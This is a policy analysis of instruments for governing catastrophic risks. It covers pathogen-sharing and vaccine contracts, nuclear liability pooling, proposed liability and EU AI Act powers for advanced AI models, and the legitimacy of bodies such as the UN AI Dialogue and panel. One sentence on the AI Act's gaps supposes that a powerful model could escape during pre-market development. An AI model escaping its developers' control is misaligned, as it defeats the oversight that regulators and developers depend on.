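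Four years of negotiations led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Under it, countries send viruses that could cause a pandemic to a WHO network of laboratories, which study them and prepare strains for vaccine makers. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* describes what companies provide in return. They sign supply agreements that promise WHO a percentage of their vaccines, drugs or tests as they make them in the next influenza pandemic, and manufacturers also make an annual payment. In these agreements, a vaccine maker can choose, for example, to donate at least 10% of its output, reserve at least 10% at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

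By its fifteenth anniversary, the PIP Framework had collected $350 million and secured about 11% of future pandemic influenza vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. It had produced more than 100 supply agreements, but most were with universities and research institutes. Only 19 were with manufacturers of pandemic products, eight of them signed in 2025, according to AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026). Those 19 cover more than 900 million doses of vaccine. At two doses per person, that would protect about 450 million people, or 5–6% of the world's population.

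The money has supported laboratories, regulators and planning in 86 countries. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, Anne Huvos calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health (Huvos, 2026). Its main promise is untested, though, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011.

Companies accepted these terms because they needed the viruses and the price was low. Their combined payments have averaged roughly $25 million a year, while the industry sells several billion dollars' worth of influenza vaccine annually. The menu also let each company choose the contribution that suited it.

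This leverage doesn't extend to companies that copy existing antiviral drugs, because they don't need a virus sample that WHO could withhold. In a joint statement on influenza preparedness, IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, and two other trade groups complained that makers of generic antivirals were signing only voluntarily, although they supplied most of the world's antivirals. The groups also reported that unclear national rules on access had stopped one manufacturer from using the best available strain in 2021, which reduced its vaccine production capacity by 40%. A bargain over access can therefore reduce vaccine supply if companies don't know whether they may use what they receive.

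### The dispute over the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after COVID-19 vaccines had gone first to the countries that could pay most. It extends the influenza bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Under Article 12, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, each "participating manufacturer" signs a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests for the disease as they are produced. It must donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

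A company making 50 million doses a month would thus aim to supply WHO with 10 million of them, at least 5 million free. WHO would receive its share as doses are produced, so the poorest buyers would not have to wait until richer ones had finished buying. But the target applies only to companies that take part. If those companies make half of the world's doses, WHO gets 10% of the total, although nearly half of the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

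None of this is in force. Governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and the agreement can't open for signature until they adopt that annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

Developing countries want the contracts settled in advance. More than 80 of them submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Under the Africa Group's model, countries or regions keep control of their samples and genetic data, and a manufacturer gets access only after signing a contract. These countries also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other manufacturers, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*. In September 2026, nearly every regional bloc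 that spoke at the opening of the talks called for standard contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called this a "transactional approach" that was unlikely to get good results. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that wanting to know what each side had committed to was not unusual.

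The EU accepts some binding contracts. Its own draft, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, includes them for participating manufacturers and would protect those companies from further claims on the same products. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) explains that the EU objects to imposing full obligations from the earliest stage of research, whoever the user is and whether or not a product follows. The EU fears that such terms would slow research, burden small companies and lead users to bypass the system.

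The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, objects in *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025) that the EU's approach would give countries strict duties to hand over pathogens while companies could choose whether to share anything. In its *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), it made the same complaint about a later draft from the officials running the talks.

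Industry accepts the 20% target but wants each company to choose how to meet it, through donations, lower prices for poorer countries or voluntary licences. IFPMA's *Statement at the fourth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2025) warns that rigid duties would drive companies away, and says companies will continue to get materials through other channels. Its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (IFPMA, 2026) also opposes compulsory payments and argues that the main bottlenecks have consistently been financing, regulation and delivery, "not supply". That is hard to reconcile with the shortage of COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021, when rich countries had already bought most of the doses.

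IFPMA's remark about other channels points to the contracts' main weakness. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) that a company can often get a pathogen from another source, and that tracing which sequence it used may be impractical. He would impose the duty to share when a company seeks government authorisation for its product or tries to sell it. Pakistan gave a partial answer in November, quoted in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026): "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access".

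Love has the better argument about leverage. A vaccine maker can start work from a genetic sequence in a public database, without a physical sample, as several did in January 2020. But it still needs approval from the authorities to sell the vaccine. His approach would also reach companies from the United States, which left WHO in January 2026, whenever they sold in a member country. However, it depends on governments with large drug markets, which often want lighter duties on their companies. Contracts for access at least give poorer countries something of their own to bargain with.

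That bargaining chip has already slowed the talks. In September, governments still disagreed about whether sharing pathogens would be a legal duty. A delegate from one developing country said the country could not accept the duty while richer countries refused access contracts and early benefits, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments have reaffirmed that they will finish the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They had already missed the May 2026 deadline, and when they extended it, they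 told negotiators to produce the contracts too, which makes a purely voluntary outcome less likely.

### Insuring nuclear accidents

A company becomes liable after it has caused harm, but the main purpose of liability for catastrophic risk is to make the company careful beforehand. The longest-running liability scheme for a potentially catastrophic industry is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor manufacturers and power companies had told Congress that they would not build nuclear plants if one accident could ruin them, and insurers wouldn't sell enough cover. Congress capped the industry's liability and at first promised government money for claims that exceeded the private insurance. In 1975, it began to replace that promise with a pool funded by the industry.

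The scheme now has two layers. The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of insurance. If claims exceed that, the owners of the country's roughly 95 large reactors must each pay up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. A 5% surcharge can be added for further claims and legal costs. Together the layers provide about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims.

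In return for the cap, operators give up some of their usual defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and costs after Three Mile Island. No accident has drawn on the second layer.

The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost the public $200 billion. A precaution that halved that chance would save the public an expected $10 million a year, but an operator whose liability is capped below $200 billion would save less.

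1. The precaution saves the public an average of $10 million a year.
2. It saves the owner about $7,900 a year in expected payments to the pool.
3. If the accident would also destroy an uninsured plant worth $5 billion, it saves the owner another $250,000 a year.
4. It saves all the owners in the pool together about $750,000 a year.

An owner who thinks only about money would therefore refuse to pay $1 million a year for a precaution worth ten times as much to the public. Removing the cap would not fully solve this, since few power companies could pay $200 billion. The pool does give companies a reason to support the industry's own inspectors, because each owner loses money when another is careless. But the precautions themselves come largely from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order them regardless of how much they save the owner.

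Critics call the cap a subsidy. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated its value at about $600,000 a year per reactor, a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance of a very large accident, which nobody can measure well.

### Liability proposals for AI

Trout (2024) draws on the nuclear precedent to propose that developers of the most advanced AI models be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Having a single responsible party would prevent years of argument among the developer, the companies that build products on its model and the users.

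A liability pool like the nuclear industry's would be harder to build for AI. Raising $15 billion takes about $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but $2.5 billion from each of six developers, and some developers might go out of business before a claim arrived. Unlike most American power companies, AI developers also compete for the same customers, so rivals with a right to inspect each other would learn each other's plans. An independent insurer could inspect them instead, if it had enough technical staff.

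Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages to account for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Courts award these damages on top of compensation, normally only for outrageous conduct. Weil would apply them when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $500 million, but no court could collect the damages after it happened. To make the developer face that expected cost in advance, a court would have to add $50 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, which has only a 1% chance of happening.

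The proposal addresses the fact that nobody can sue after the worst disasters, but it has serious problems. The court would have to estimate the 0.01%, and an estimate ten times too high would add $450 billion to the bill. Many developers couldn't pay even $50 billion, so Weil would combine the damages with compulsory insurance, but insurers couldn't cover such sums either. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, and this one would be 500 times. Finally, the method works only for dangers that cause some smaller harm first, because otherwise there would be no lawsuit in which to award the damages.

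Liability seems most useful for AI accidents costing up to tens of billions of dollars. It could make developers more careful about faults that can cause either small or large disasters, but a government worried about large disasters needs the power to act before a model causes harm.

### The European Union's powers over AI models

The European Commission has had such powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

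Losing market access is usually a stronger threat than a fine. A company with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, but if it earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, losing that market would cost it €10 billion a year in turnover. The Act also fills the main gaps in liability, because the Commission doesn't need to wait for victims, prove who caused what, or consider whether the company could pay for a disaster.

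The EU's AI Act also has gaps. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although a powerful model could escape or be stolen during that period. A company can also avoid the rules by keeping its best model for internal use or selling it only outside Europe. And the European Commission needs specialists who understand a model well enough to know what to order, but developers can pay them much more. The Commission's powers are too new for there to be evidence of how often these gaps matter.

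### When each instrument fails

A designer can rule out many instruments early by asking what would make each one useless for the hazard in question.

| Instrument | It fails when |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Cheats can hide the work or clean up before inspectors arrive |
| Trade limits | Outsiders can prosper by trading with each other, or no substitute exists |
| Contracts for access | Companies can get the same thing elsewhere, or a government seizes what they promised |
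| Liability | The harm exceeds what anyone can pay, or victims can't show who caused it |
| A regulator's orders | The danger arises outside its territory or before its powers apply |

Inspection also fails when a government runs the forbidden programme itself and other governments would rather not accuse it. Chemical inspectors can visit a factory on a few days' notice, but only a member state can demand a search of a suspected weapons site. A framework could reduce this problem by letting its inspectors start such a search on their own evidence.

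Trade limits suit hazards that travel in goods. Customs officers could check a refrigerator for CFCs or inspect a shipment of AI chips, but a trained AI model can cross a border as a file. Oil would also be harder to restrict through trade than CFCs, because countries that refused to join a ban could supply a large market among themselves for decades, and members would hurt their own economies if they cut off trade before they had enough substitutes.

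A contract for vaccines doesn't guarantee delivery, because governments can block exports. In spring 2021, India restricted vaccine exports during a severe wave of COVID-19, and the Serum Institute of India, the main supplier to the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, stopped most deliveries for months. Under the Pandemic Agreement, emergency trade measures should be targeted and temporary, and the annex should make it easier to export vaccines. A firmer annex would have the governments that host factories promise to allow exports of WHO's share, since only they can keep that promise.

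The successful cases all combined instruments. The chemical convention used trade limits to make inspection worth accepting. The ozone treaty paired trade limits with money for poorer countries and substitutes that producers could sell. American nuclear operators share the cost of accidents, and a regulator can shut their plants. An annex that relied only on withholding pathogens would have no second instrument to reinforce it, and adding Love's condition on sales would provide one.

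## Testing whether the arrangement is legitimate

A framework that combines inspections, trade limits and liability can still fail if governments or the public don't accept its right to decide. Virus sharing broke down this way when Indonesia withheld its bird flu samples. It is better to look for such weaknesses before an aggrieved government or group exposes them.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

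Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two reasons why people accept decisions that bind them. The first, "input", is that the people affected or their representatives took part. The second, "output", is that the decisions solve problems people care about. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt of Boston University added "throughput", which covers how the decisions are made, such as whether outsiders can follow the discussion, whether anyone answers for mistakes, and whether some participants have hidden influence.

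Schmidt argued that results, participation and procedure affect legitimacy in different ways. Strong results can make up for narrow participation, and wide participation can make people more patient with weak results. A fair procedure cannot make up for weak results or narrow participation, because few people notice it, but a secretive or corrupt one can discredit a framework that otherwise does well.

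An arrangement can be legitimate on some grounds but not on others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, when seven governments met privately in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. India had tested a nuclear device the year before, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The UN climate summits, by contrast, include almost every government, but the members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus and a few countries can hold up the rest.

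| Ground | Nuclear Suppliers Group | UN climate summits |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 48 governments; most importing countries have no seat | Almost every government, with observers |
| How they decide | Consensus, in private | Consensus, partly in view of observers |
| What results | Export controls that make weapons programmes harder to equip | Near-universal agreements with national targets too weak to meet their goals |

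Importing countries have long complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group behaves like a cartel. The complaint gained force in 2008, when the group exempted India from one of its main conditions after heavy American lobbying. A group like this can regain some legitimacy by publishing its reasons and hearing outsiders before it changes its rules. Climate summits need a different remedy, such as separate talks among the largest emitters, because inviting more participants would not strengthen the targets.

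### Waiting for everyone to agree

The main argument for wide participation is the all-affected principle, which holds that people who bear a risk should have a say in how it is governed. The main reply is that negotiation takes time, and that delay and deadlock also lead to deaths.

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and an agreement among all governments would halve that chance but take five years to negotiate. If ten governments could negotiate an equally effective agreement in one year, waiting the extra four years for all governments to agree would add about two percentage points of risk, or 16 million expected deaths.

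The club's agreement would be in force for 19 of the next 20 years, and the universal one for 15. The club therefore saves more lives only if its agreement is at least 79% as effective as the universal one. That is plausible if its members carry out nearly all the dangerous activity, but unlikely if outsiders can continue it or withhold something the club needs, as Indonesia did.

Another problem with the reply is that countries can have a say without having a veto. A framework can let a small group act in an emergency and require the wider membership to renew the measure within a set period, for example a year. Countries would then have influence without being able to delay the first response. The government most eager for consensus may be one that profits from deadlock, so designers should be wary when a hazard producer argues for giving everyone a veto.

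### Whether companies should have seats

Many arrangements for dealing with global problems include companies and campaigners alongside governments. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2023) describes these "multistakeholder" bodies as assemblies of groups that affect a problem or are affected by it. Most include business, civil society and government, but some leave governments out. Supporters argue that companies bring competence because they understand the technology and will have to carry out many of the decisions.

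Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, argues against this kind of governance in his 2018 book *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy*. Governments at least claim to represent their citizens, and other governments can hold them to a treaty. In a multistakeholder body, the convener decides which groups count as stakeholders and often who speaks for them. Companies then sit as equals beside the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Gleckman objects that this gives private interests public authority without making them answerable to the public.

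*Multistakeholderism*, from the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, suggests that some corporate leaders want to manage crises jointly with others because they fear market-based solutions will lose public acceptance unless the public is more involved in globalisation. One example is the World Economic Forum's network of 40 to 60 working groups, in which people from business, universities, government and civil society propose global policies.

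Gleckman's objection applies to some bodies much more than others. Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis, who study internet governance, argued in 2015 that people use "multistakeholder" for arrangements with little in common. They classified them by the kinds of actor that take part and how authority is divided among them. One kind of actor may have authority over the rest, all may have the same formal powers, or each may have different powers. They also warned against treating multistakeholder governance as good in itself, since the right form depends on the task.

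The International Labour Organization shows that companies can have votes without taking over a government's authority. Since 1919, each country has sent two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and each delegate votes independently. Employers hold a quarter of the votes if every delegation is complete. A new labour convention needs two-thirds, so employers can't block one alone. A convention binds a country only after that country ratifies it. Each government must select its business representatives in agreement with the country's most representative employers' organisations, so the convener doesn't choose them.

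Gleckman's objection is strongest when an unelected convener picks the companies and those companies share in the final decision. It is weaker when companies only give evidence, although advisers can still shape a decision by choosing which options are considered. In the labour model, workers have organisations that represent their interests against those of employers. The people whom a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would kill have no comparable organisation, so a designer who copied the model for catastrophic risks would have to fund one.

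### Who defines catastrophic risk

Rules about who participates apply only after someone has decided which dangers count. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a narrow research community has had too much influence over that decision. They were criticising their own field, as both then worked at research centres in it, at Oxford and Cambridge.

Cremer and Kemp say that the field's most influential work combines total utilitarianism with transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism values exploring modified or artificial forms of human life. Strong longtermism gives priority, at least in some situations, to whatever is best for the far future. Together, the three led to a definition of existential catastrophe that includes any permanent failure to reach advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, a world in which people live sustainably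 and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe, just as extinction would.

They think few people share this outlook. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The field's money also came from few sources. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a funder founded by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

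Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual belief may be true, but they worry that researchers who rely on a single unusual outlook will misjudge which risks matter and may recommend dangerous measures to prevent them. They want to separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction, bring in a wider range of people, and make policy recommendations through more democratic processes.

One reply is that concern about catastrophes doesn't depend on transhumanism or longtermism. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts mainly the deaths and losses of people alive today, already justifies much more government spending on prevention. But Shulman and Thornley also partly support Cremer and Kemp, because they say democratic governments could not adopt a strict longtermist policy, which might demand extreme sacrifices from the present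 generation. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the loss of 10% of humanity, doesn't depend on transhumanism or longtermism either.

The evidence about who holds these views is also weaker than the conclusion requires. Philosophers' opinions reveal little about the public's, and a survey of transhumanists doesn't measure the beliefs of people who study pandemics or nuclear war. The funding figures are more informative because they show how few people could decide which research went ahead.

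Another reply is that the public may judge rare dangers badly. Even in the World Economic Forum's network, hardly anyone picked infectious diseases as the most likely crisis of 2026. But Cremer and Kemp also recommend deliberation, in which people would have time to hear evidence before deciding. In 2021, a Global Assembly of about 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed climate change. It had little visible influence on that year's climate summit, but it showed that such a body is possible.

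Cremer and Kemp's critique is more convincing on questions of value, such as how much to sacrifice for future people or how large a risk to accept, than on factual questions, such as how fast a virus could spread. Separating fact-finding from decisions therefore also helps here. Specialists can estimate the risks, and a more representative body can choose the thresholds and priorities. The specialists should state their assumptions, because the way they define a term can settle a question of value before the representative body considers it.

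### Experiments on public acceptance

Survey experiments can show whether participation changes people's opinion of a decision. Researchers describe the same decision to different people, randomly vary who they say took part, and compare the answers. Most of this work concerns climate policy or national parliaments, and very little deals with catastrophic risk.

The study most relevant to the choice between companies and campaigners is *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer (2013). They found people favoured including environmental groups and scientific institutions in global climate policy, but not business. Including civil society raised public support, and excluding it lowered support. Changing existing practice affected support more than the practice itself did, so a framework that admits campaigners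 and later removes them may be less popular than if it had never admitted them. Organisers trying out a new group of participants should announce a trial period at the start.

Balance between interest groups also matters. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *Inequality in interest group involvement and the legitimacy*, found that people thought less of a decision when some groups had more access than others. They thought even less of it when the policy favoured the groups with more access, but a policy that gave the under-represented groups what they wanted did not fully repair the damage. This suggests that a good safety rule may not excuse a process dominated by companies.

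Including more states also seems to increase public support. In experiments published by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve in 2013, several thousand people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States compared climate agreements that differed in cost, membership and penalties. Agreements with more countries attracted more support, but so did cheaper ones. An expensive universal agreement could therefore be less popular than a cheaper one among fewer countries.

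Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested procedure and performance together in a 2019 survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. Both affected people's confidence in international organisations, which supports the idea that they are separate grounds for legitimacy. However, fewer features made a difference in climate governance than in economic governance.

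These findings apply only partly to catastrophic risk. Respondents judged short descriptions of fairly familiar issues, with no emergency under way. During a pandemic, they might care more about speed and expertise and less about who attended. Surveys in Western democracies are also a weak guide to opinion in China or Nigeria. There is little research on how the public views partnerships between governments, companies and campaigners, which is why Koliev and Bäckstrand (2024), in *The Public Legitimacy of Multistakeholder Partnerships in Global Environmental Governance*, ran experiments in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States.

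Acceptance also doesn't establish legitimacy in the sense of a right to decide. The chemical industry's safety programme seems to have reassured people without reducing pollution. An arrangement could likewise be popular in the countries that run it while endangering people elsewhere.

An organiser who wants better evidence could adapt the method Rasmussen and Reher (2024) used in *Public opinion towards Interest groups*. They showed about 3,000 people in each of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States two realistic cases in which a parliament invited business groups and cause groups to give evidence, and randomly varied the balance between the two types of group. The organiser could instead use cases about a decision to release a dangerous AI model or resume risky virus research, and could also vary how much time the decision makers had.

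### The UN's dialogue on AI governance

The UN's new forum on AI is a useful test case because its founders wanted to include everyone. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel by consensus in August 2025. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), opened the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" and limited both bodies to non-military AI.

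The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), far more than at the early AI summits. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. Other counts of participants range from 2,200, in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to 4,200, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

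Entry was not entirely open. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, by Richardson (2026) of the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes a closed meeting of delegates whom the organisers had reviewed beforehand. African representatives complained that visa refusals keep their experts out of global discussions. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the process "partly open", meaning civil society faces moderate barriers to taking part.

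People who couldn't travel had other ways to contribute. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held months of consultations. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group. But participants at a follow-up meeting of the Global Network Initiative wanted to know more about how these contributions shaped the agenda.

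Companies could speak but had no formal control over the outcome. The United Nations let outside groups speak in the thematic sessions, along with governments, if they had signed up in advance. Outside groups could also apply to co-chair a thematic discussion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told delegates that governance had fallen behind AI and called on governments, companies and others to cooperate. The co-chairs then wrote the summary themselves.

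Executives had closer access to leaders outside the Dialogue. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a new commission of about 44 members that brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission first met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. AI executives also joined G7 leaders at their June summit. Someone who examined only the Dialogue would therefore underestimate the companies' influence.

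The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, was the most important government to hold back from the Dialogue. When the UN launched it in September 2025, only the United States pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and a White House official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, the United States called the Dialogue and the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It still sent a speaker to Geneva, who urged governments to treat industry as a full partner. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as outside or on the edge of the process, while Brookings says it took part at working level.

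China took the opposite public position. Its ambassador said the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and should focus on building countries' capacity, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's own AI cooperation organisation, so a government can evidently support a universal forum while also building a smaller organisation.

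The Dialogue made no binding decisions, and the resolution gave it no power to do so. The co-chairs' 18-page summary came out in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI has great promise if people weigh its benefits against its risks, gaps in capacity between countries need investment, human rights and especially children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. Governments did not negotiate the text, which Global Partners Digital says reduces its political weight.

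The four areas do little to address catastrophic risk, since nothing in them would require a developer to test a model or a government to restrict one. According to Brookings, governments put capacity-building first in the consultations, while nearly every other group put safety first. EJIL: Talk! found that participants said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The agenda is also limited to non-military AI, which excludes some of the most dangerous uses.

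One two-day meeting is too little to judge the Dialogue a failure. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that gives the forum its legitimacy also makes agreement harder. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test of results, because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the Dialogue.

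### The UN's scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years and report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or employer and bars UN staff. According to the Inquirer, the Secretary-General recommended the members from more than 2,600 candidates. It also reports an American complaint about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose them.

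The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected that the expert Russia nominated was linked to a state-owned bank. Because members voted on the whole list, they couldn't reject one candidate without rejecting the other 39.

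Governments broadly agreed that the UN's AI panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 experts work mainly for such companies in the United States (Oweke, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). Four members can't control a report, and they may know things that others don't. The greater weakness is that the panel's own leaders have to write its detailed rules, because governments couldn't agree on them. By contrast, member governments set the rules for the UN's climate science panel.

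The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. It warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, which was a clearer account of the danger than the co-chairs' four areas later gave. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at a Swedish university, questioned in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* whether the report had established the panel's independence. The panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests.

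The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and afterwards, but it doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. It goes further on funding by encouraging contributions "that are made public". Naming the donors without the amounts only partly makes their contributions public.

Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report gave so much space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which some prominent members research. Cremer and Kemp have a similar worry about a narrow community setting priorities. The emphasis may well be right, since a catastrophe would harm far more people than most existing problems with AI. But the panel should explain how it chose its topics, so that readers can tell whether it based the choice on evidence or on its members' research. Tucker and colleagues say their criticism is not evidence of capture.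 The panel would answer much of it by publishing members' declarations and a rule on recusal.

### An audit of participation

An auditor can test a framework's legitimacy without deciding which theory of democracy is correct. Most of the evidence is in registration lists, meeting records and drafts, if the organisers keep them.

| Check | What to compare | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Each group's share of attendance, speaking time and accepted changes to the text | A group fills seats but hardly speaks, and its proposals disappear without a reason |
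| Resources | Delegation sizes, and who paid for travel and advice | One delegate faces teams of dozens, or a company secretly pays for a supposedly independent voice |
| Exclusions | Refused applicants against published criteria | No written reasons, or opposite answers to similar applicants |
| Objections | Complaints received, time taken and remedies given | Only the official who refused entry can review the refusal, or the answer comes after the meeting |
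| Results | What each decision obliges someone to do, and by when | Several rounds of meetings that leave the dangerous activity unchanged |

The influence check compares a group's share of attendance with its share of speaking time and of accepted changes. Suppose people from low-income countries make up 12% of those attending, have 6% of the speaking time and propose 1% of the changes that reach the final text. The auditor should then find out what they asked for. If they were content with the draft, the 1% figure is harmless. If they proposed 40 changes and the drafters rejected nearly all of them without giving reasons, their attendance made the process look more inclusive than it was.

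Delegation size matters most when sessions run at the same time. A government that sends one person to a meeting with four parallel sessions misses three-quarters of the discussion. Paying for more delegates helps, but the auditor should also check where the money comes from. The UN resolution encourages companies, among other donors, to pay for the travel of participants from developing countries. That could widen participation or leave people dependent on the companies they are there to discuss. The auditor should look for a published amount beside every name and prefer a common fund that donors can't direct to particular delegates.

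An auditor who checks exclusions should start with everyone who applied, not just those who attended. A random sample of 50 refusals is enough to show whether the organisers usually gave reasons. The sample should also include people who attended but never got to speak, and people who were invited but denied a visa, since a host government's refusal has the same effect on the meeting as an organiser's. After Geneva, several civil society coalitions asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice for speakers, and a way for people who didn't get to speak to contribute, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

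The UN resolution gives outsiders no formal way to challenge a refusal. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, mainly among European and Central Asian countries, offers a working model. Members of the public can complain to its compliance committee that a government has denied them information or a chance to participate. The committee can't force a government to act, but it publishes its findings, and the member governments usually endorse them. A framework on catastrophic risk could have a similar panel, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days before each meeting. The panel should be able to admit someone provisionally, since a favourable ruling is of little use after the meeting.

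A national audit office or a university from a country with little at stake could carry out the audit, with a fixed budget that the members approve in advance. The secretariat that ran the meeting shouldn't do it, and neither should anyone who hopes to run the next one. Organisers also have to collect the data during the meeting, because speaking times and what happens to each proposal are easy to record then but very hard to reconstruct a year later. The Dialogue's new co-chairs would therefore have to decide what to record before delegates arrive in New York.
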